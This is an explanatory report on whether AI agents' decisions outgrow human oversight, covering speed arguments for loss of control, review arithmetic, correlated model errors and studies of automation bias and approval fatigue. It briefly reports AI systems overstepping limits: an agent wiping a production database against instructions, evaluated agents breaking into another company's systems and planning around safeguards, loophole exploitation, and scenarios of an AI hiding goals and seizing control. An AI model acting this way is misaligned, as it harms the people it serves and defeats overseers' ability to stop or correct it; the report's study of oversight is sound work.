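# When AI systems decide faster than people can review: the worst cases and the evidence

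## What is the scenario, and who has put it forward?

Software now makes many choices that people used to make, such as which insurance claim to pay, which bank transfer to block or which line of a program to change. An automated decision is a choice with real effects that software carries out without a person deciding that particular case. Human oversight is the work of monitoring, approving, correcting, stopping or reversing what such software does. Some researchers fear that automated decisions will outgrow human oversight. In its worst-case form the fear is a chain of three links:

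1. Automated decisions pile up faster than people can catch the errors in them.
2. Attackers exploit the detection lag, which is the time from a harmful act to the moment when someone able to stop it understands what is happening.
3. People can no longer tell real records from fabricated content (text, images, audio or video that someone has made or altered to pass as a record of something that did not happen), so they cannot work out what to stop.

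Different people have argued for different steps in this scenario. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the first step in 1960, and the research group AI Impacts later based an argument about human extinction on it. The security writer Bruce Schneier has warned about people who use AI to attack other systems.

### Agents and their overseers

Much of the current concern is about AI agents, which are systems in which an AI model plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, treat this cycle as what makes a system an agent. Such a system can try one approach, fail, and try another without a person typing anything in between. The software around the model can include checkpoints where the agent waits for a person's approval.

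A person who must approve each action before it happens is *in the loop*. The system then runs at that person's pace, and a queue forms when there is too much to approve. If the person instead watches and can intervene, they are *on the loop*, and the system runs at its own pace. An error may then do its damage before the person reacts.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval is largely a formality unless the reviewer has good enough evidence, time to weigh it, the power to step in and a way to change what happens next. These conditions help distinguish failures that look alike from outside. A reviewer with forty seconds per case lacks time. A reviewer who has an hour and still approves a bad case, perhaps because of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong), has reviewed badly. A manager who reads an accurate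 warning and leaves the system running has both evidence and time. Only the first failure is a problem of speed, and slowing the machine down would not help the manager.

The same paper does not recommend that a person oversee every action. Automated checks and limits on what an agent may do without further authorisation can keep consequential actions few enough for people to assess.

### One story through all three links

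An invented example shows how the steps in the scenario would connect. A health insurer hands its claims to a group of AI agents, which settle 60,000 a day. Thirty employees check a random sample, and each can properly examine 40 claims a day. The insurer's review capacity, meaning the number of decisions its people can properly check in a given time, is therefore 1,200 a day, or 2 per cent of the claims. If one decision in a hundred is wrong, the agents make 600 wrong decisions a day and the reviewers see about 12 of them. This works well enough for a year, because most errors are small and customers complain about the ones that hurt them.

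Then a criminal group discovers that the agents approve almost any bill just under $900 if it comes with a hospital discharge letter in a certain format. The group's own agents write and file 5,000 such claims over a long weekend. About 100 of them land in the reviewers' sample, where each one looks ordinary. An analyst doesn't notice the pattern until Thursday, and by then the insurer has paid out about $4.5 million.

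The analyst asks the claimants for proof. The criminals send fake scans, letters and voice messages from invented doctors. Honest patients also send scans and letters, and the investigators cannot tell the real ones from the fakes. On Friday a recording spreads online in which the head of claims appears to order staff to refuse cancer patients. The recording is fake, but few people believe her when she says so, since she would also deny a real one. The directors could shut down the agents, but that would also stop payments to every hospital they deal with. If the agents keep running, the company will go on paying the criminals. The directors put off the decision until they know more, and the false claims keep arriving.

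### The argument from speed

Wiener made an early version of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960). He wrote that machines act far faster than people over a limited range of tasks, and that this matters even if the machines are no more intelligent than people. People may be able in principle to understand everything such a machine does, but only after it has finished, when criticism comes too late. He compared this to driving, where the car may hit a wall before the driver has seen the danger and braked. To avoid disaster, he argued, human understanding has to keep pace with the machine's performance.

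Wiener also saw that the power to stop a machine is of little use without the information to use it. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but give no sense of their position, so the patient cannot stand. He also gave the example of a bottle factory running at maximum output, whose owner learns six months too late that he should have stopped it and goes bankrupt on bottles he cannot sell. The owner's loss is roughly the rate of production multiplied by the delay, so a slow process with a long delay can do as much damage as a fast one with a short delay. Wiener's general point was that two controllers operating on very different time scales will have trouble working together, whichever is faster.

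He concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, because its action is too fast and too hard to undo, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they want. Whether a machine acts too fast for people to interfere and whether its action is too hard to undo are empirical questions, and the answers differ from system to system. An error that someone finds after a month and reverses with one command may do very little harm.

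AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, which Katja Grace and two co-authors wrote in 2024, takes the worry from a single machine to a whole civilisation ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). It has four premises:

1. Progress in AI may bring very rapid change in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
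2. Faster change leaves people with less meaningful control, because they need time to choose in a way that is better than random.
3. Events could come to move so fast that people play a negligible part in them.
4. A future that people have no continuing part in choosing will probably be bad by human standards.

AI Impacts distinguishes four empirical claims about how AI brings rapid change. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace; developers may produce new AI systems faster than earlier technologies of similar importance; AI may speed up the invention of other things, such as weapons; and society may change faster as a result. The three-link chain depends mostly on how fast systems act. Fast development also matters because it leaves less time to learn from a warning. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who argues that if highly capable systems follow soon after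 the first serious incidents, research and policy will not have absorbed the lesson.

The premise about control is partly obvious, since choosing well takes time. How much control people lose as decisions speed up is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what they can settle beforehand. An insurer that caps daily payments to new claimants has exercised some control before the first claim arrives, however quickly the agents work afterwards. The prediction that people will come to play a negligible part is also empirical, though it is partly about what they will choose to allow. The final premise combines a forecast with a value judgement, and no study of reviewers or attackers can settle it.

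AI Impacts also lists objections to the argument. AI may not accelerate progress much more than other technologies have. It will probably speed up the detection of dangers and the response to them, as well as the dangers themselves. Deliberate steering may have little to do with whether civilisations survive. The destruction of humanity would be an extremely rare event, so the burden of proof should be high. The argument would also cast suspicion on many technologies without showing which ones deserve it. The objection about faster detection matters most for the three-link chain, because an insurer that can buy agents to pay claims can also buy agents to check them. The demand for strong proof is a much weaker objection to predictions of smaller disasters than to predictions of extinction.

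A companion page, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, argues that people will hand most decisions to AI because it decides better, more cheaply or faster. It also gives a counterargument, that people who own software far superior to themselves have not generally lost power as a result. This is a good reply when the owner sets the task and sees the result, but a weaker one when the software takes thousands of actions that the owner never looks at.

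### How bad is the worst case?

Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot correct or stop an AI system's harmful conduct, either temporarily or permanently. Published definitions differ on how lasting it must be. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a United Nations press release, uses the term for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, which could include one that lasts only an afternoon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, reserves it for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

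Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the scenarios in the literature and sorted them into degrees based on their severity and persistence.

| Degree | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | A coding system wiped a company's production database although its instructions were to change nothing |
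| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | In the fictional "CyberChain Reaction", an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people pull the systems offline |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent harm | Human extinction |

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in economic losses. The figure is an inflation-adjusted version of the $1 billion threshold that a 2011 US government risk assessment used to decide when a cyberattack on data becomes a national event. They do not count deviation as loss of control, because the concrete scenarios they found in the literature all describe something worse. They also leave out gradual human disempowerment, which they consider too uncertain to place on the scale.

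The invented insurer's $4.5 million is a deviation by this measure. At $900 each, the criminals would need more than 1.5 million successful claims to reach the bounded degree. One insurer is unlikely to pay that many before somebody notices, but hundreds of insurers might if they all ran the same model with the same weakness. Such correlated errors, which many systems make together because they share a model, data or rule, could turn a local failure into a national one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers them possible among agents built on a common model, but found little evidence of them in deployed systems.

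### A failure that needs no hostile machine

The insurer's agents had no aims of their own. The criminals intended the harm, and the agents applied a flawed rule very quickly. Similar harm could happen even without criminals. *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (Schneier, 2026) describes AI systems that exploit loopholes nobody asked them to look for. For example, a researcher tried to teach a robot vacuum cleaner to avoid bumping into things, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back. Schneier considers this kind of exploit more dangerous than a deliberate attack, since people might never find out about it.

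Better-behaved systems would not remove the problem entirely. Stix and colleagues expect ordinary malfunctions to happen occasionally even if developers solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) adds that agents that individually have no such fault could still develop harmful behaviour when they interact.

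The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term *passive* loss of control for cases where people delegate important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee, or stop checking because they trust the results. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like. The report noted that passive loss of control had received particularly little study. In the better-known scenario, a single capable system acquires goals that conflict with those of its makers, hides them and takes power. The report calls this kind of failure *active* loss of control, because the AI system itself undermines human control.

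Active and passive loss of control call for different evidence and different remedies. The active kind requires a system that can conceal its behaviour, carry out long plans and resist attempts to stop it, while the passive kind requires only a large flow of decisions, broad permissions and thin review. Giving reviewers more time per decision helps them with honest errors, but may not help if an agent has falsified the record. The UN panel made this point about an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel wrote that the danger was "not only a question of speed", because agents may learn to plan around the safeguards. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* presents such agents as one possible route to loss of control and gives no estimate of its probability.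 The two kinds of failure can also occur together, because an overloaded reviewer is less likely to notice an agent that hides what it does.

### What would support or undercut each link

Cases would support the first link if decisions exceeded review capacity, errors did serious harm before anyone looked, and the reviewers would have recognised those errors if they had seen them in time. If reviewers had enough time to examine the wrong decisions and approved them anyway, the cause was bad review. The link would weaken if spending limits, automated checks and easy reversal kept the harm from unreviewed errors small even as the volume of decisions grew.

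The second link can be tested by comparing the time attackers need with the time defenders take to detect an attack. The link gains support if attackers finish before defenders understand what is happening, and if an earlier alarm would have prevented the damage. It loses support if automation speeds up detection as much as it speeds up attacks, or if the victims had a warning and did not act on it.

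To support the link about fabricated content, evidence must show both that people and their tools fail to tell fakes from genuine records and that this failure changes what someone does, for example by delaying a shutdown. Poor scores in a laboratory test establish only the first. An investigator who cannot judge a voice recording by ear can still call the speaker back on a known number. If such checks work under pressure, the link is weak however good the fakes become.

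Evidence for each link separately would not prove the whole chain, because the chain also requires each failure to contribute to the next. Evidence of that would have to come from an event in which a review backlog gave attackers an opening and fabricated content then delayed the response. The event would fit the bounded version of the scenario if people could eventually contain the harm, and the strict version if they could not.

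## When does a flow of decisions outgrow the people who check it?

Whether reviewers keep up with a system depends on four quantities. Let D be the number of automated decisions a day, e the share of them that are wrong, r the share that people review, and c the catch rate, which is the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer recognises as wrong when shown them. If reviewers pick their cases at random, they see D × e × r wrong decisions a day and recognise D × e × r × c of them. The rest take effect:

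errors that pass each day = D × e × (1 − r × c)

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 decisions a day and get 1 per cent of them wrong. Its staff review 4,000 decisions, or 4 per cent, and recognise 70 per cent of the errors they see. Reviewers therefore see 40 of the day's 1,000 errors and catch 28, while the other 972 go undetected.

Reviewers never looked at 960 of those 972, and they looked at the other 12 and approved them. This company's problem is mostly too little review and, to a lesser extent, poor review. Training that made every reviewer perfect would raise the number of errors caught each day from 28 to 40, while doubling the number of reviewers would raise it to 56. The 70 per cent is an assumption, and only tests on real reviewers can show the actual figure for a given job.

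The formula gives a poor result for a company that has no idea where its errors are. If software could sort the cases so that the 4,000 reviewed decisions contained half of all the errors, the same reviewers would catch 350 a day.

### When volume grows faster than accuracy

The problem can grow even as models become more accurate. If the company's error rate halves while its volume grows tenfold, it makes five times as many errors, with the same number of reviews to catch them.

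| | Now | Ten times the volume, half the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a day | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Decisions reviewed | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrong decisions that reviewers see | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong decisions that reviewers catch | 28 | 14 |
| Wrong decisions that pass | 972 | 4,986 |

The company makes five times as many errors even though each decision is half as likely to be wrong. Its reviewers are unlikely to notice, because they now encounter 20 errors a day instead of 40, so the system seems to them to have improved. Hiring more reviewers would not fully solve this. If people reviewed all one million decisions and still missed 30 per cent of the errors, 1,500 would pass, which is more than pass today.

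The company also gets ten times as much done, and any one customer is less likely to suffer an error. That may be a good trade when the mistakes are small and a refund can fix them. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that it is a bad trade when errors cause severe or irreversible harm, because the absolute number of failures then matters. That number rises whenever volume grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

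Naito's main concern is growth over time. The review load is the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs, and reviewers can do their job properly only while it stays within their available hours. If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load will eventually exceed capacity. If the load grows at 30 per cent a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling capacity once postpones that point by only 2.6 years, while permanently cutting the load by 95 per cent postpones it by 11.4 years. Naito therefore prefers to limit the number of items coming in.

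The mathematics is simple and correct, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about growth. If capacity could grow by the same percentage as load, for example because software took over more of the checking, load would never overtake it. Naito doubts that capacity could keep up, because a person who is accountable for the result would still have to verify the checking software. The paper calls its constraint "an uncalibrated hypothesis", but it cites data on sudden surges. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. No office can train examiners that quickly, but one month's surge does not establish steady compound growth.

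### From the error to the stop

The harm from a fault depends on how long it runs as well as how many errors it causes each day. Harm before a stop is roughly the number of wrong decisions a day, times the cost of each, times the detection lag in days. A fault that causes ten wrong decisions a day at $500 each costs $15,000 if it runs for three days and $30,000 if it runs for six. If the fault spreads, harm grows faster than the lag. When the daily number of wrong decisions starts at ten and doubles every day, the total is 70 after three days and 630 after six, so doubling the lag multiplies the harm by nine.

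The lag is the sum of several delays. A case may wait in a queue before anyone opens it, and a fault may run for days before a reviewer happens on an example. Someone who notices a problem must then find the cause and remove it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way into the run, and the visible symptom appeared after a further two-thirds of the run. In 31 per cent of the runs an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but in none of them did the response fully remove the error. The response typically changed the next action but not the false belief behind it, so the same problem came back.

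An AI model annotated the data in that study, and the only human check on its labels was a comparison with existing ones. The sample shows that an alarm and a remedy can be far apart, but it contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents notice a mistake and recover.

### Why queues fail before they are full

The company's agents also refer some doubtful cases to a separate desk, where a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. The desk can complete 100 reviews an hour, but it may still have problems when fewer than 100 referrals arrive each hour.

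In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random moments, review times vary at random, and the desk takes cases in order. Write μ for the number of reviews the desk can complete in an hour and λ for the number of cases that arrive. The average time from a case's arrival to its finished review is then

1/(μ − λ) hours

With 90 arrivals an hour, the average delay is six minutes. With 99, it is an hour. Ten per cent more work makes the delay ten times as long, even though the desk is still below its capacity. At 100 arrivals an hour, the delay has no stable average, and the backlog tends to grow for as long as the arrivals continue.

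This happens because cases arrive in bunches. Reviewers cannot save the idle minutes from a quiet spell for later, so they need spare capacity to clear each bunch. They have room for ten extra cases an hour in the first situation and one in the second. The average number of cases at the desk, which equals the arrival rate times the average delay, rises from 9 to 99.

How much a review delay matters depends on how long the action can be undone. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents, calls this period the reversibility window and treats human review as too slow once the expected wait exceeds it. Suppose the desk's cases are payments that go out automatically after 30 minutes unless someone objects. In the simple model, fewer than 1 per cent of cases miss that deadline when 90 arrive an hour, but about 61 per cent miss it when 99 arrive. Under *SARC*, the software would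 refuse an action if nobody could review it in time, which protects the company from bad payments but also delays good ones.

Waits in real queues can be longer than in the simple one, because some cases take far longer than others. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that can either do its tasks by hand or review AI drafts of them. In the paper's example, a task takes an hour on average by hand and 51 minutes with AI, but in about one in seven AI-assisted cases an error slips past review and comes back as a long repair job. When one task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait before work begins of about 33 minutes for the manual team and 42 minutes for the AI-assisted one. The AI-assisted wait is longer, despite the shorter average task time, because tasks behind a repair job must wait for it to finish. At higher volumes, once the manual team comes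 close to its limit, the AI-assisted team has the shorter wait.

In their model, a minute spent on one draft delays every other draft in the queue, so a sensible reviewer in a busy office checks only the more suspicious ones. In one calculation, as risky drafts become more common and the queue grows, the reviewer's best policy shifts from checking any draft with at least an 11 per cent chance of error to checking only those with at least a 33 per cent chance. A draft with a one-in-five chance of being wrong would then no longer be checked.

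This result comes from theory and simulation, not field data, and it assumes that reviewers weigh costs sensibly. If it holds in practice, r and c fall as D rises, and what looks like careless review may result from overload.

### What a sample can find

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at chosen points, along with monitoring and batch review. Random sampling is the simplest version of this, and it can do more than the 28 errors out of 1,000 suggest, because one fault often produces many errors.

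Suppose a fault causes an error in one decision in 10,000, which at this company means ten a day. Reviewers sample 4 per cent of decisions and recognise 70 per cent of the errors they see, so they have a 2.8 per cent chance of catching any given error. On average they catch the first one after about 36 errors, or 3.6 days, though chance makes this vary widely. About one such fault in seven would go undetected for more than a week, and one in twenty for more than ten days.

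If volume grows tenfold and the number of reviews stays at 4,000, the average delay before anyone notices the fault is still about 3.6 days, because the sample contains as many spoiled decisions as before. But the fault now spoils 100 decisions a day, or about 360 before anyone notices, and a company that tracked only its detection time would miss the increase.

All this assumes that someone who recognises one error will find the fault behind it. The hypothetical insurer's reviewers had about 100 false claims in their sample, but each one looked ordinary. When a fault produces errors like these, the catch rate is close to zero, and a larger sample hardly helps.

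Even if reviewers find no errors in a large sample, the system could still be making many each day. Suppose they check 4,000 decisions for one serious kind of error, such as a payment to the wrong person's account, and find none. If the true rate of such errors is p, the chance of 4,000 clean checks in a row is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/4,000. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, by which the error rate after n clean checks could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives the exact form, which hardly differs at this size. For the company's 100,000 decisions a day, the upper limit is therefore about 75 errors a day, assuming reviewers catch every error in the decisions they check. If they miss 30 per cent, the limit rises to about 107.

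Showing that an error rate is lower takes many more checks. For software that reads financial documents, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that it takes 2,995 checks without an error to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in a thousand. One in a million takes about three million checks, which would occupy the company's reviewers for two years, and the company would probably have replaced the software by then. Short trials prove very little. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports that AI agents did no damage in eight attempts at several office tasks. The true rate of damage on such a task could still be as high as 37 per cent, or 21 per cent after sixteen attempts without damage.

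Sampling finds faults that repeat, but it is close to useless against a single rare error that nobody can reverse. If one decision this year would ruin the company, a random sample has a 2.8 per cent chance of including it, and the review would help only if it came before the decision took effect. To prevent the error, the company would have to forbid that type of decision or require a person to approve it in advance, and both require knowing the type beforehand.

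### When errors come together

The rule of three assumes that the checks are independent. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same figure of 2,995 for software that flags AI-written text, but warns that the calculation can fail when the sampled documents share an author or come from the same prompt. Decisions by copies of one model have much more in common than such documents do, so the calculation can fail for them too.

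Suppose that all of the company's agents share a flaw that makes every decision wrong on one day in a hundred and none wrong on the others. The long-run error rate is still 1 per cent. After 99 good days the reviewers have made 396,000 checks and found no errors. Applying the rule of three to those checks gives an upper limit of less than one error a day, but the true average is 1,000. The company has only 99 independent observations, one for each day, which are too few to rule out a flaw that causes errors on three days in a hundred.

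Correlated errors are easier for an overseer to detect than scattered ones. On the day they occur, almost any handful of reviews would reveal that something was wrong, whereas a scattered fault can go unnoticed for a week. But correlated errors do damage quickly. At 100,000 decisions a day, an hour's delay means more than 4,000 wrong decisions.

Correlated errors also make a second AI system less useful as a check on the first. If two checkers each miss 30 per cent of errors independently, together they would miss only 9 per cent, but two copies of the same checker might miss the same 30 per cent.

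Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The figure was 60 per cent across 71 models, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 per cent. It was 42 per cent across a larger set of 349 models, where random choice would give 13 per cent. (Reid and colleagues' study for the Australian government attributes the 60 per cent to the full collection of more than 350 models, but it comes from the smaller set.) Models from the same company picked the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

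Adding more copies of the same model as checkers helps little. If the errors of n checkers have an average correlation of ρ, their pooled judgement is equivalent to that of about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent checkers. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Even a million copies would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5. Using models from different companies may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, although some of the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

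*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such figures depend on what one would expect from independent models, since even models with nothing in common would fail together on hard questions. This is a fair criticism of the claim that models are too alike, but a company's second checker still fails on the hard cases, whatever the cause. A different model may help if the cause is shared training, but if the cases are hard for every model, the checker needs better information. All these measurements also come from quizzes and forecasts, and the correlation among agents at work in a real company could be higher or lower.

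### Oversight saturation and the oversight gap

Several recent papers have named the condition in which review falls behind. Most offer definitions and arguments, and their central claims still need data. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most writing on the subject is either conceptual or reports controlled studies of narrow, rather artificial checking tasks.

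Reid and colleagues, of the Gradient Institute, use the term *oversight saturation* for the point at which the volume of agent activity overwhelms reviewers' attention, so that they trust the system too much or approve repeated requests by reflex. They support the idea with earlier research on automation bias and fatigue and report no measurements of their own. Their definition covers both lack of time and lack of care, but they describe a test that could distinguish them. An organisation plants known errors among the cases, or uses old cases whose right answer it has established without time pressure, and checks what reviewers catch under their normal workload. If the same reviewers do much better with more time, the problem is volume.

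In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) discuss software teams in which a person must approve each change that an agent writes. They argue that when the ratio of the rate at which agents generate decisions to the rate at which a person can verify them passes some threshold, review stops working altogether and becomes a ritual in which the reviewer sees that the automated tests have passed and signs. They add that more automated tests make this worse, because reviewers then look at the test results instead of the code.

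Part of this follows from the definitions, because any fixed number of reviewers will have too much work at some volume, but the sudden collapse does not. When reviewers take on only as many cases as they can handle properly, as in the arithmetic above, the share of decisions that people check falls smoothly as volume grows. An abrupt change would have to come from how reviewers behave under pressure, which only observation could establish. Romanchuk and Bondar write that their argument needs no empirical calibration of the threshold. That is true of the claim that some limit exists, but a manager would need to know the threshold to tell whether a team has passed it.

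The *oversight gap* is the difference between the oversight a system needs and the oversight it gets. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define it for companies that use AI to develop further AI, and they distinguish it from the capacity to oversee. A company with enough skilled people and good tools can still have a gap if it skips checks to save money or time. In their account, automation could widen the gap or narrow it. Agents produce more work for people to check, and researchers who write less code themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. But AI systems may come to make fewer errors than people, they leave detailed logs, and they could take over some of the checking.

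Chan and colleagues propose tracking the gap by randomly sampling AI-generated work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments. For each item, the company would record what review it received, what defects were found later, how serious they were and how long they took to find. That would supply real values for much of the arithmetic above, including the detection lag. It is still a proposal, and they rate its feasibility as low to moderate, partly because people disagree about what counts as a defect in work such as a scientific paper. The measure also counts only the defects that somebody eventually finds, so a company that was bad at finding them could report a small gap.

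## How well do people check the decisions they do see?

The calculations above assumed that reviewers recognise 70 per cent of the errors they see. Researchers can measure the real catch rate by planting errors and counting how many people notice. In the experiments described here, the rate was always below 70 per cent, and in the largest it was about 14 per cent.

### When the computer is wrong and the gauges are right

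The best-known early experiments come from aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work she and her colleagues published in 1999, describes a test in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

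Students without the aid missed 3 per cent of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 41 per cent. The aided students also followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, even though the gauges or the map contradicted them. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions. Automation bias can lead people both to miss events (errors of omission, in Skitka's terms) and to follow wrong instructions (errors of commission).

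Both groups had the same tasks and the same few seconds to respond, so lack of time does not explain the result. The aided students had taken in the warning that the computer could make mistakes, but they often relied on it anyway. They even overestimated how many mistakes it made, guessing on average that it was about 82 per cent reliable when the true figure was 94 per cent.

Although the students were poor at checking the computer, those who had its help still did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it.

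Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a test in which pilots made the same kind of mistake. During a simulated flight, the alert system falsely indicated an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. Afterwards the same pilots wrote that the alert alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

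Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, distinguish automation bias from anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a machine's answer if they see it before forming their own. An insurance reviewer who opens a file already marked "approve" may read every page and still judge the claim more favorably than they would have without the mark. More reading time would not remove this effect, but the insurer could hide the mark until the reviewer has recorded a decision.

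### Confident reviewers and silent defects

The flight experiments are more than 25 years old, and their aid only gave advice. A recent experiment tested people overseeing an AI agent that does the work itself. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a defect that an automatic check caught, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect that the check missed. The researchers had warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

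Participants readily noticed the visible failures. Of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, they fixed 28, or 39 per cent. They recognised four more but failed to fix them, so they caught about 45 per cent in total. After 34 of the 43 tasks in which a silent defect remained, participants rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

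In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory check, such as running an example or questioning the agent, but often the extra step could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill, and the agent's version ignored them. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work might not have shown this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have shown it, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 cases, and they misread it in five of those. A manager who looked only at activity logs would have seen that most participants did extra checks, but not whether those checks could reveal the defect.

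Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they did not. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair. Participants set their own pace, so the misses were due to poor review rather than a lack of time. The two problems are harder to separate in a busy office, because a reviewer who spends twice as long on each case reviews half as many.

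More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The catch rate also depends heavily on which errors the researchers plant, as participants fixed the defect in 75 per cent of cases on the easiest task and 8 per cent on the hardest. The figure of 45 per cent is therefore specific to these tasks, and a company would have to measure its own catch rate. The finding about confidence is more likely to carry over, and it suggests that a company can't learn its catch rate by asking reviewers how sure they are.

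### Approval fatigue

Many coding agents ask the user's permission before they run a command or change a file, so users often get dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading these requests after seeing many of them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. A perfect reviewer would do the same if only three requests in a hundred were bad, so the rate alone does not prove that users are careless. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew was a coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it.

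About 17 per cent of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue could explain the difference, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

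Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. Developers may be more careful with their own projects, and 13.6 per cent is probably too low an estimate for them. Still, the gap between the testers and the software is very large. The testers refused only six commands that the software would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

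Many developers have also stopped answering permission requests on their own projects. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with these requests switched off, and 62 per cent of users have either used that setting or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

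Some requests tell even a careful reader very little. Most of them show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A command to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises everything in the script. A user who approves it without opening the script might be tired, or might think that reading every script would defeat the purpose of having an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against taking repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

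*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. General carelessness does not seem to explain this. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 per cent, not significantly lower than the 67 per cent among the others. Actions need to be checked separately from code, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished program.

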